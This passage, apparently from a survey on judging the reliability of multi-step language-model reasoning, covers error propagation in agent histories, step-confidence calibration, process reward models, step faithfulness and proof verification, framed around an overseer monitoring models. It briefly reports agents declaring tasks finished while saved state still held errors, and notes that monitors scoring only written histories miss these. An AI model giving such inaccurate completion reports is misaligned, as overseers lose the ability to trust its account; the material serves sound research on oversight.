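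They then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The higher this share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models with extended reasoning were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers, which may explain the difference.

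The effect may be common in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues reviewed records of agents' failures and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (a simulated online store) and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it. These are rough estimates, because whether a step in such a task is correct is often a matter of opinion.

This effect lowers the overall success rates of later steps and the chance that a chain with an error recovers. It doesn't change the chance of an error-free chain, which depends only on how often steps succeed when no earlier step has failed. The product of the steps' overall success rates therefore falls further below that chance.

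One remedy is to hide the errors from the model. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy improved when the model saw only the most recent turns, although this works only if the task doesn't depend on older turns. Asking models to check their previous answers had mixed results. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small programming models often reproduced a failed program when they could see it. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, starting afresh beat reflecting on the failure by 6.1 percentage points. With 7 billion parameters, the two methods did equally well, but reflection used 2.5 times as much text.

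Hiding an error can do harm if its effects remain. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied 319 situations in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a plan. Two other models took over, and the team measured how many of the next few entries they got right. The models got 66% right with a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value, and 51% with a note that contained no useful information. They got 44% right when the team edited the history to show that the agent had entered the correct value, and 50% with the unedited history. The corrective note also made clear that work remained and appeared to come from the user, so its accuracy may not be the only reason it helped.

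A second experiment varied both whether an agent's database update took effect and what message the agent received afterward. When the update failed, the task success rate was 28% after a false report of success and 45% after a true report of failure. When the update took effect, a true report of success raised the rate from 38% to 49%.

Such mismatches also occur without any editing. In the runs from which Pakhomov and colleagues took their 319 situations, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times, and in 393 of these cases the plan still contained a wrong value that the system had confirmed as saved. An overseer who scores only the written history could easily miss such errors, so a reliable estimate for an agent's run also requires checking the state it left behind.

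## Are the step confidences good enough to combine?

Even the right rule gives a wrong estimate if the step confidences are wrong. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, but always states a confidence of 0.95. The table compares the product of its stated confidences with the true share of error-free chains.

| Steps | Product of stated confidences | Error-free chains | Ratio |
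|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1.72 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.005 | 15 |

The ratio is (0.95/0.90)ⁿ for n steps, so it grows by nearly 6% with each step. The difference between the two columns peaks at 0.26 for 13 steps, then shrinks because both numbers approach zero. A calibration error measured as a difference can therefore look better on very long chains even as the estimate becomes more misleading.

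Long chains require very accurate step confidences. To keep the product for 50 steps within 10% of the true value, the step confidences can be only about 0.2% too high on average. If the true success rate per step is 98%, measuring that rate with a standard error of 0.002 takes about 5,000 labeled steps. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel, so the danger is overconfidence shared across steps. Using the lowest step confidence instead of the product avoids compounding this overconfidence, but even with perfect step confidences, it gives only an upper limit on the probability that the whole chain is correct.

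Two sets of step confidences can both be calibrated and still give different products. In the previous section's example, half of the model's tasks are easy (98% of steps right) and half are hard (82%). A scorer that gives every step 0.90 is calibrated, but its product for ten steps is 0.35, while 48% of chains are free of errors. A scorer that distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones gives products of 0.82 and 0.14, which match the share of error-free chains for each kind of task and average 0.48. But confidences may also rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Lin and colleagues point out that calibrated steps don't rule this out, and that nobody has found a condition on step scores that guarantees a calibrated product.

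### Overconfidence in chains of four questions

Lin and colleagues' experiment with four unrelated questions per chain shows how much of the product's error comes from overconfidence. Qwen2.5-32B stated average confidences between 0.90 and 0.98, but only 73–79% of its answers were right.

| Condition | ECE of single steps | Chains with all four right | ECE of the product | ECE of a learned combiner |
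|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, shared context | 0.175 | 42.0% | 0.420 | 0.145 |
| Mathematics, separate contexts | 0.184 | 38.0% | 0.528 | 0.039 |
| Trivia, shared context | 0.159 | 29.3% | 0.361 | 0.132 |
| Trivia, separate contexts | 0.203 | 28.7% | 0.466 | 0.175 |

Multiplying made the calibration error 2.3 to 2.9 times as large. For mathematics questions in a shared context, the product of the stated confidences averaged 0.840, exactly twice the true success rate of 0.420. Replacing each stated confidence with the model's actual accuracy at that step lowers the product to 0.372. The error therefore has two parts:

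0.840 − 0.420 = (0.840 − 0.372) − (0.420 − 0.372) = 0.468 − 0.048

The first part is overconfidence and the second is dependence between the steps. Overconfidence is about ten times as large, and the two affect the estimate in opposite directions, so an overseer who corrected only for dependence would raise the estimate and make it worse. Multiplying worked well here when the numbers were accurate. In separate contexts, the accuracies for mathematics questions multiply to 0.392, and 38.0% of the chains were fully right.

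The learned combiner is a logistic regression on the number of steps, which was the same for every chain, and the mean, minimum, maximum and product of the four confidences. It doesn't model dependence, so its lower error comes from correcting the inflated confidences. This correction is easy to make if past chains have labels, but a low ECE doesn't show that the combiner can distinguish good chains from bad ones.

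### Stated confidence at the first error

Recalibration can't help if a model states the same confidence for right and wrong steps. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested whether confidence falls when a model makes a mistake. Four open models made 15,200 attempts at problems from GSM8K and MATH-500. After every step, the models stated their confidence in that step and their confidence that all the steps so far were right.

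Theron kept only problems that a model solved in some attempts and not in others, so that the errors didn't come from problems far beyond its ability. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each chain without seeing the confidences. In a check on ProcessBench, it found the exact step of the first error in 85 of 100 faulty chains and recognized 97 of 100 sound chains as sound. The final data contained 2,017 chains with a located error.

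| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 (14.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains with a located error | 489 | 701 | 761 | 66 |
| Step confidence at the first error | 95.3% | 97.6% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Running confidence at the first error | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Average running confidence in error-free chains | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Errors at which running confidence fell by 10 points or more | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
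| AUROC of step confidence among steps at the same position | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.522 | 0.500 |

The AUROC values are close to guessing. Theron counted every step after the first error as off track, so later steps are more often off track, and the step's number alone had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74, better than either confidence. For this reason, the values compare only steps at the same position. The labeling is also unfair to the step confidence, since a later step may follow correctly from the wrong result. The confidences at the first error don't have this problem, but they are almost as high as those in error-free chains.

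Taking the lowest running confidence in the chain didn't help either, since it predicted a wrong answer with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.55.

The running confidence should fall as doubtful steps accumulate, and it should equal the product of the step confidences so far if each one is conditional on the earlier steps being right. At the first error, Qwen's running confidence was about nine points above that product and only 0.2 points below its confidence for that step alone, so the model seems to have repeated its step confidence instead of combining it with the earlier ones. The evidence is weaker for the other three models, because their step confidences were so close to 100% that the products were less than two points below the running confidence.

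Although the confidences contained little information, they influenced what the models wrote next. Theron cut chains off at the first error, replaced both confidences with either 10% or 95%, and let the model continue. Llama reached the right answer in 20.8% of continuations with the low confidences and 10.6% with the high ones. For Phi-4, the figures were 24.5% and 2.0%. Asking for step confidences can therefore change the rest of the chain, and a model that routinely writes "99%" after a wrong step may be making its own recovery less likely.

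An external monitor could use this effect by inserting a low confidence wherever it suspects an error, but false alarms do harm. When the prompt also told Llama to recheck its work if its running confidence was below 50%, the low numbers raised its success rate by 15.9 points after a wrong step and lowered it by 22.8 points after a correct one. The intervention pays off only if the share of alarms that are right exceeds

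harm / (gain + harm) = 22.8 / (15.9 + 22.8) = 59%

The threshold was 28% for Qwen, 81% for Mistral and 21% for Phi-4, though the harm measured for Phi-4 could be due to chance. False alarms also accumulate. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps has only a 77% chance of raising no alarm over five correct steps.

Theron's study didn't include larger models or models with extended reasoning, so its results may not apply to them. It also tested only confidences the model wrote while solving the problem. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) explains why a separate check might do better. If a model always writes the most probable answer, those probabilities can't show that another answer was better. A later evaluation draws on a different distribution, so it can disagree with the original choice.

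Token probabilities also had problems in Zhao's study of entropy trajectories. With Qwen2.5-7B on 300 GSM8K problems, the ECE of one such score rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. The first-step scores for all 300 problems lay between 0.802 and 0.818, so they barely distinguished one chain from another. Zhao compared the scores with the correctness of the final answer rather than of each step. Average confidence stayed nearly constant, so the rise in ECE may only mean that chains with at least eight steps are more often wrong.

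### Evidence from frontier models

The closest evidence on frontier models concerns their confidence in whole answers, not in individual steps. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents that answer questions from documents. In one condition, GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more. These confidences averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. If a model were this overconfident at each of four independent steps, multiplying its confidences would give 94%, while the true chance of getting all four steps right would be 47%. Claude Fable 5 spread its confidences over a wider range.

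More capable models are often better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the larger model of a generation consistently had the better Brier score, for example 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview versus 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. More reasoning effort also helped GPT-5 somewhat. But reasoning can also inflate confidence. On logic problems in *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the ECE of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.341 before it solved the problem to 0.472 afterward, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. It would therefore be unwise to multiply a frontier model's step confidences without first testing their accuracy on labeled steps.

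### Calibration of process reward models

A separate scorer avoids some of these problems, but its scores can also be too high. *Know What You Don't Know* tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on partial solutions by six models. It compared each score, read as the probability of success, with the share of completions that reached the right answer. The ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500 and from 0.24 to 0.51 on harder problems from the AIME mathematics competition.

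One reason is that the scorer has no information about which model will finish the solution. On AIME, Llama-3.2-1B solved 0.4% of problems in a single attempt and R1-Qwen-7B solved 14%, so the same opening steps should get very different forecasts depending on which model continues them. Another possible reason is that the score reflects whether the steps so far are correct rather than whether the model will succeed.

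The usual corrections are temperature scaling and similar methods, which apply one fixed curve to every score. They worked when a scorer was too optimistic everywhere, as with the weakest model on MATH500, but typically failed on AIME. The paper instead retrained the scorer's final layer on completions of 500 training problems. The new layer predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. For quantile β, the training loss is

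β × (success rate − prediction) if the prediction is too low

(1 − β) × (prediction − success rate) if it is too high

The loss for the 10% quantile penalizes overestimates nine times as heavily as underestimates, so the prediction is a cautious lower estimate. With the middle quantile as the forecast, the ECE fell to 0.09–0.15 on MATH500 and 0.004–0.10 on AIME. The AIME result looks better than it is, because most attempts fail and a forecast near zero is usually right. When every range of scores counted equally, regardless of how many cases it contained, the remaining error on AIME was 0.13–0.40.

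The improvement matters when a system uses the scores as probabilities, for example to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is log(0.01)/log(1 − p), rounded up. A system that estimates p as 0.9 when the true rate is 0.5 would sample two solutions instead of the seven it needs, which gives only a 75% chance of at least one success.

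The original scores led the system to sample only about one solution per problem, and Llama-3.2-1B answered 22.8% of MATH500 correctly. With the recalibrated scores, it used 64% of the 64-sample budget and answered 46.2% correctly, close to the 47.6% it reached with all 64 samples.

Newer methods improve on this. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) learns the whole range of likely success rates and ensures that a higher quantile never gets a lower prediction. It was generally better calibrated than quantile regression, but it couldn't recover useful estimates when the underlying scores were unreliable. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) trains several reward models and another network to combine them. It beat quantile regression on every benchmark tested. Temperature scaling and two similar corrections again helped little.

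All three methods calibrate forecasts of eventual success. An overseer who wants to multiply step scores instead needs a scorer calibrated against labels for whether each step is correct, preferably on steps that follow a correct prefix.

### Step scores from repeated solutions

If the model is closed and no trained scorer fits the task, an overseer can compare a chain with other solutions to the same problem. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* samples 20 solutions and looks for steps that recur in the correct ones. The simpler version scores each step by how close it is in meaning to steps in correct solutions. The other version turns each solution into a graph of intermediate results and the operations that produce them, then finds the largest structure that graph shares with the graph of each correct solution. A small network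 trained on these shared structures can then score the steps of a new chain without knowing the right answer.

The graph version had the highest AUROC in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, with values from 0.58 to 0.81. The probability that the model assigned to "True" when judging a step had an AUROC of only 0.40 to 0.53. However, the graph version's ECE was between 0.18 and 0.41, which is as large as the errors that made the product unreliable in the chained-questions experiment. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes the scores as well calibrated.

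A majority vote can replace known answers for finding the shared steps, but the effect on AUROC depends on the model. On MoreHopQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the switch barely changed AUROC for Phi-4-reasoning (0.662 to 0.661) but lowered it from 0.647 to 0.573 for Llama 3.1 8B. The solutions selected by the vote overlapped with the correct ones by about 80% for Phi-4-reasoning and only 28% for Llama. This method would give a high score to a mistake that most solutions share and a low score to a correct but unusual step.

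These scores are therefore more useful for finding a suspicious step than for estimating the reliability of a chain.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

Even accurate step confidences may not predict whether the answer is correct if the model didn't get the answer from those steps. Researchers test this by changing a step and observing how the model continues. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the example of a solution that adds 3 apples to 5. If someone changes the line to "5 + 7 = 12", the model may continue with 8 without mentioning the change, correct the error and return to 8, or continue with 12. An error in the written step changes the answer only in the last case.

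Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured this effect for individual steps in eleven models. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, then averaged the two effects. The second test detects steps that matter but repeat information from elsewhere in the chain. For example, changing a step might lower the probability by only 0.02 when the earlier steps are intact but by 0.30 when they are also changed, which gives a score of 0.16.

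On MATH problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. Many of these low-scoring steps were calculations, and in some the model appeared to check its work. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

Other experiments remove steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 frontier models on judging the sentiment of reviews and on school mathematics. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, removing a step changed the answer less than 18% of the time. For two DeepSeek-R1 models on mathematics, it changed the answer 91–93% of the time, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54%. How much the written steps matter therefore varies greatly with the model and the task, and judging the sentiment of a review hardly requires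 them.

A step can also be unnecessary because another step contains the same information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing or deleting a single step rarely mattered, and attributed this to redundancy. So the model may have used a step even if deleting it makes no difference.

The format of the chain can distort such tests in the other direction. Many chains end with a line such as "The answer is 8", and a model may copy it. When *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) removed only this line from GSM8K solutions, the measured effect of corrupting late steps fell nearly twentyfold for a model with 3 billion parameters. Earlier studies that kept the line may therefore have overestimated how much the last steps matter.

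Models also often settle on an answer before they stop writing. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of the answer after each step and found that it typically jumped to a high value, often in a single step, and then stayed there. Stopping at the jump shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. This is somewhat at odds with the results of Zhao and colleagues, who found influential steps scattered throughout the chain and somewhat more common toward the end.

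An aggregation rule can underestimate how likely an answer is to be right if it counts steps that don't affect the answer. If ten independent steps each have a confidence of 0.95 but the answer depends on only six, multiplying all ten confidences gives 0.60, while the chance that those six are all right is 0.74. Using the lowest score can cause the same problem, because that score may belong to a step that makes no difference. A rule can also overestimate, since a model may settle on a wrong answer by a process that the text doesn't show and then write mostly sound steps around it.

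It is hard to tell from the text which steps are unimportant and could be left out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares two similar sentences from model reasoning that raise the possibility of a mistake. One hardly changed the probability of the final answer, while the other raised it by 0.42. Finding such differences requires many extra runs of the model for every step, which usually takes far more compute than scoring the steps.

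High and low step confidences therefore shouldn't be weighted equally. If every step in a written argument is correct, the answer is right, however the model found it, but a wrong step is much weaker evidence that the answer is wrong.

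## Step scores against one verdict on finished answers

Several studies compare combining step scores with judging the whole chain once, using the same finished chains, and their results disagree. Much of the disagreement arises because some studies count a chain as correct if its final answer is right, while others require every step to be right. The best method also depends on the purpose, since the one that is best for choosing among answers may give poor probabilities or fail to find the faulty step.

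### Seven scorers on mathematics and conversations

In *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. GSM8K problems took 5.1 steps on average, and the model used a calculator at each step. CoQA conversations, each about a text, had 13.5 questions on average. Seven methods then scored the results. Each gave either one score for the whole chain or a score for every step. When every step was scored, the lowest step confidence became the chain's score.

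The table shows the AUROC when a chain counts as correct only if every step is right.

| Scorer | GSM8K: whole | GSM8K: lowest step | CoQA: whole | CoQA: lowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| Llama as judge | 0.586 | 0.676 | 0.522 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| Trained scorer | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |
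| Reward model trained on preferences | 0.450 | not tested | 0.381 | 0.493 |
| Token probabilities | 0.649 | 0.395 | 0.523 | 0.849 |
| Internal activations | 0.608 | 0.750 | 0.792 | 0.919 |

On CoQA, all seven methods did better when they scored each answer than when they gave the whole conversation a single score. To catch 90% of the conversations with a wrong answer, the trained scorer had to flag 73% of the correct ones when it gave a single score, but only 17% when it scored each answer. The task favors step scores because a conversation has no final answer that depends on all the others. A conversation counts as correct only if every answer is correct, so a single score has to reflect one wrong answer among a dozen right ones. The model answered 81.2% of the questions correctly but got only 16.1% of the conversations entirely right.

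On GSM8K, scoring steps instead of finished answers helped the trained scorer but lowered GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC from 0.880 to 0.670. When scoring single steps, GPT-4.1-mini could catch at most 48% of the faulty chains without flagging every chain, apparently because it gave the top score to every step in about half of the faulty chains. It may have done worse on steps because a judge that sees the complete solution can compare the result with the problem, whereas an early step may look sound until its consequences appear. Token probabilities did worse than guessing at the step level. Mavi and colleagues attribute this to the calculator's output altering the text of each step.

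The scorer was trained to rate each step after any errors in the earlier steps had been corrected, so its scores should resemble the confidence that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct. Multiplying such scores would be the natural way to combine them, but the experiment tested only taking the minimum.

The comparison also depends on how chains are labeled. When Mavi and colleagues counted a GSM8K chain as correct if its answer was right, the trained scorer's AUROC was 0.869 with one score and 0.872 with step scores, so the advantage of scoring steps fell from 0.064 to 0.003. GPT-4.1-mini still did much better with one score (0.895) than with step scores (0.662).

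### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The two labels differ when a chain reaches the right answer through a wrong step. Mavi and colleagues found 60 such chains among 879 test cases. In one, the model assumed that two people were 5 and 15 years old, which the problem didn't state. The answer was still right because it depended only on the sum of their ages. The true number may be higher, since they also report that 65.6% of the answers but only 47.6% of the steps were right.

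Step scores were better at catching these cases for four of the six methods tested. The trained scorer flagged 60% of them when it scored each step and 37% when it gave the whole answer a single score. GPT-4.1-mini was again the exception, flagging 30% by step and 50% with a single score. The best method missed 24 of the 60 cases.

Flagging such a chain helps someone who plans to reuse the method or train a model on the solution, but someone who needs only the total of the two ages loses a correct answer.

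### Choosing among answers in 14 subjects

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of verifier built on the same underlying models. An outcome scorer and a step scorer each read the chain once and output numbers, and the step scorer's lowest score serves as its score for the chain. The other two verifiers write out a check first. One gives a verdict on the final answer, and the other goes through the steps, stops at the first error and accepts the chain only if it finds none.

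In mathematics, the team trained the verifiers on PRM800K's human labels and used them to choose among 16 solutions. The step scorer beat the outcome scorer, as earlier work had found. Both written checks did better than either scorer, and the one that judged the whole chain did slightly better than the one that judged each step.

The results changed on MMLU-Pro, whose multiple-choice questions cover 14 subjects, including law and health. The outcome scorer now did about as well as the step scorer, and the written step check did worst. Written verdicts on the whole chain were the most robust, with gains in every subject. They also did best on graduate-level science questions outside the training data. On medical and legal questions, they beat the written step check on one model's chains and matched it on another's.

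Lee and colleagues found that written verdicts on whole chains took 0.0571 seconds per chain, over 100 times as long as either scorer that reads the chain once. The written step check took about half as long as the verdict because it stops at the first error. Lee and colleagues recommend the step scorer when chains are short, the step labels are accurate and speed matters.

All these tests choose the single chain with the best score. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, note that a simple majority vote sometimes beats this method, even when the scores come from a good process reward model. They derive a better use of the scores, in which each chain votes for its answer with the weight

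log [Pr(score if the chain is right) / Pr(score if it is wrong)] + log [q(m − 1) / (1 − q)]

Here q is the chance that a chain is right and m is the number of different answers. The formula assumes that the chains are independent once the true answer is fixed and that all wrong answers are equally likely.

For example, suppose there are four possible answers and 40% of chains are right. The second term is log(0.4 × 3 / 0.6), or 0.69. If a chain's score is five times as common among wrong chains as among right ones, the first term is −1.61 and the weight is −0.92, so the chain counts against its own answer. A majority vote would count it as a full vote for that answer, and an ordinary weighted vote would give it a small positive weight.

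The best weights varied greatly across combinations of model and scorer, so Kuang and colleagues learned them from problems with known answers. Averaged over 35 combinations on MATH500, the learned weights outperformed an ordinary weighted vote with about 21% of the computation. An overseer with several chains can therefore benefit from step scores without treating them as probabilities.

### Why step scores may get worse with length

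Lee and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the step verifiers' poor results on long chains. Let uₜ be the true chance that step t is right given that the earlier steps are, and let ûₜ be the scorer's estimate. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the error in the logarithm of the chain-level estimate is the sum of the step errors

dₜ = log ûₜ − log uₜ

The theorem makes three assumptions about the random part of these errors:

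- Its variance, averaged over the steps, is at least σ².
- Errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, and the covariance of closer ones is never below −ρ.
- σ² is greater than 2kρ, so errors don't cancel each other out completely.

For a chain of T steps, it follows that

average squared log error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T

The proof expands the variance of a sum into the sum of the variances plus twice the covariances. The variances contribute at least σ²T. At most kT pairs of steps are close enough to be correlated, so the covariances can reduce the total by at most 2kρT.

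Suppose the errors in the steps' log scores are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. After 25 steps, the typical log error is 0.05 × √25 = 0.25, so the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.28. After 100 steps, the factor is about 1.65. The log error from a bias shared by all steps grows faster, in proportion to the number of steps rather than its square root.

Under the theorem for whole-chain scorers, their average squared log error stays below a constant, however long the chain is. This is much weaker than it sounds, because Lee and colleagues assume that the variance of the error doesn't grow with length. A judge may well miss more in a longer text, so this assumption needs testing. The constant could also be large, in which case multiplying step scores would still be more accurate for short chains.

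The theorems don't match the experiments closely either. They concern the product, while the step scorer in the experiments used the minimum. They also assume that if the final step is correct, all earlier steps are correct too, which rules out recovery from an error. But 15.3% of the chains in ProcessBench contain a wrong step and still end in the right answer.

Those chains are a separate reason for the step verifiers' failures. When the label was the final answer, both kinds of step verifier did particularly poorly on them, and got worse as they grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, while whole-chain verifiers improved with size. To check whether the whole-chain verifiers had memorized the answers, Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other chains. Accuracy dropped considerably, so the verifiers were using the steps. But the chains that the step verifiers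 did poorly on are the same kind that Mavi and colleagues wanted to catch, so a step verifier that rejects them may be doing what an overseer wants.

On MMLU-Pro, step verifiers got worse at predicting whether the answer was right as chains grew, and whole-chain verifiers held up better, though the evidence on length is only suggestive. Lee and colleagues also correlated each verifier's gain over a majority vote with the average chain length in each subject. The correlation was −0.61 for the written step check, −0.06 for the step scorer, 0.32 for the outcome scorer and 0.40 for the written verdict. With 14 subjects, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.53 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so only the written step check's decline with length is significant.

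Noisy labels are another possible cause. Humans labeled the mathematics steps, but a language model labeled those in the other subjects. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped step labels in the mathematics data, the step scorer did much worse. The written step check was more robust, but its training data may have caused a different problem. The team kept a written check only if all its step verdicts matched the labels. Long chains have more verdicts to match, so the training data contained too few of them. Better labels and a looser filter let more checks through but didn't improve the results, so this explanation remains uncertain.

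### A probability for the answer

Few of these comparisons test whether the scores work as probabilities. Mavi and colleagues report calibration on GSM8K, using the correctness of the final answer as the label. For the two strongest scorers, a single score for the whole answer was better calibrated than the lowest step score. The expected calibration error was 0.075 with the single score and 0.144 with the lowest step score for the trained scorer, and 0.088 and 0.280 for GPT-4.1-mini.

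Two weaker scorers showed the opposite pattern. Using the lowest step score reduced the ECE from 0.291 to 0.159 for the Llama judge and from 0.339 to 0.279 for the activation-based scorer. The lowest of several step scores is usually lower than a single score for the whole answer, which may offset overconfidence even if the step scores are poor indicators of whether each step is correct.

The trained scorer's results show why an overseer should choose a method for each purpose. Its two versions ranked chains almost equally well by whether the answer was right, but the single score had about half the calibration error of the step scores. An overseer who needs the probability that an answer is right should start with the single score. There is less evidence about estimating the probability that every step is right, because Mavi and colleagues don't report calibration error for that label.

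### Accepting or rejecting a proof

A proof with a wrong step is worth little even if its conclusion is right, so checking each step should have an advantage over judging the whole proof. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, using 429 competition proofs that experts had graded. The open model GPT-OSS-120B either judged each proof as a whole or judged every step separately and accepted the proof only if all its steps passed. A third method judged the whole proof with a strict prompt that required a rigorous justification for every step.

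The reported results imply that about 94 of the proofs were correct. The table's estimates of how many proofs each method accepted are based on the same results.

| Method | Correct proofs accepted (of about 94) | Flawed proofs accepted (of about 335) | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof | 74 | 26 | 89% |
| Each step separately | 34 | 4 | 85% |
| Whole proof, strict prompt | 25 | 1 | 84% |

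Separate step checks let through far fewer flawed proofs but rejected nearly two-thirds of the correct ones. In long proofs, even a small rate of false alarms per step is enough to cause this. Mahdavi and colleagues concluded that judging the whole proof works best. However, the strict prompt had a similar effect to checking the steps separately, so much of the difference between the first two rows may come from the judge's strictness rather than its ability to tell good proofs from bad ones.

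A fair comparison needs equally strict judges or equal amounts of computation. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) divided proofs into chunks of a few lines and had a model look closely at each. With similar computation, this method found errors better than repeated reviews of the whole proof, and smaller chunks worked better than larger ones.

Whole-proof verdicts can also be too lenient. In another test by Mahdavi and colleagues, GPT-5 judged 48 proofs, each containing a critical error, and accepted 7 of them. Taking the majority of five judgments didn't solve the problem, presumably because the model tended to make the same mistake each time.

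Tests on research-level proofs are very small. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) used 21 proofs, 11 of them valid. A judgment counted as right only if the verdict was correct and, for a flawed proof, the judge also identified a faulty step. Two whole-proof methods based on GPT-5.4 models got 16 and 15.3 right on average over three runs. A method that read the proof one sentence at a time got 18.

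Sun's own system also judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. It expands each step into a detailed argument and records which facts come from the proof and which from outside sources. It accepted none of the ten flawed proofs but failed to verify three valid ones, partly because it lacked conventions that experts leave unstated. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly with a single prompt to find flaws or gaps. Sun suspects that the model had prior exposure to material about these public problems, but the result still makes it hard to conclude that research proofs require step checks.

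The strength of the judge also matters. According to *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), small models often gave credit to a late step that relied on an earlier mistake. Larger models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the earlier mistake into account and gave less credit. Combining step scores is therefore riskier with a weak judge, whose scores may not reflect how the steps depend on each other.

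### Finding the faulty step

In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to read a proof once and name the first wrong step. They compared this with more detailed checks on 350 proofs in algebra and number theory. Their system breaks each step into small inferences, examines the suspicious ones, and translates some of these into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs.

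The table shows how often each method gave the correct verdict on the whole proof, and how often it also identified the first wrong step if there was one.

| Method | GPT-5.4: verdict | GPT-5.4: verdict and step | Qwen3.5-9B: verdict | Qwen3.5-9B: verdict and step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading of the proof | 88.3% | 72.3% | 76.0% | 53.7% |
| Small inferences, checked in words | 88.0% | 73.4% | 86.0% | 71.1% |
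| Full system, including Lean | 93.7% | 81.4% | 89.1% | 74.0% |

Splitting the proof helped the small model greatly but gave GPT-5.4 only four more exact answers out of 350. GPT-5.4 improved substantially only with the full system, which adds evidence that doesn't depend on a language model's opinion of the proof. This evidence has to concern the original claim, and Lean may prove a translation that differs from it. When Wang and colleagues loosened the test for faithful translation, GPT-5.4's exact score dropped to 70.9%, below its score from a single reading.

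*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) checks proofs without using a formal language. A model rewrites the proof as self-contained blocks, each stating its premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each block, assuming that the blocks it depends on are correct. The scores that the chain rule multiplies are conditional in the same way. In this method, though, another call to the model reviews the reported errors and decides which ones matter, so a single minor objection doesn't cause the proof to be rejected.

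On 200 competition proofs, with eight runs each, the block method and a whole-proof judge both found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the block method raised 28% fewer false alarms. On 16 research-level proofs with 24 known errors, a single run of the block method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for the whole-proof judge, a difference of about three errors. Their precision was almost the same.

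Barkallah and colleagues also graded the original steps one by one, with and without the rest of the proof, and both versions did worse than the full method. Rewriting the proof and then judging it in one call still beat the ordinary whole-proof judge. Some of the gain therefore comes from stating the premises clearly rather than from checking the parts separately, and an overseer who scores steps as the model wrote them misses this benefit.

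### Splitting claims for fact-checking

Fact-checkers face a similar choice when a sentence contains several claims. They can check the whole sentence against the evidence, or check each claim separately and combine the verdicts. Usually, one unsupported claim makes the whole sentence unsupported, which is the minimum rule applied to yes-or-no scores.

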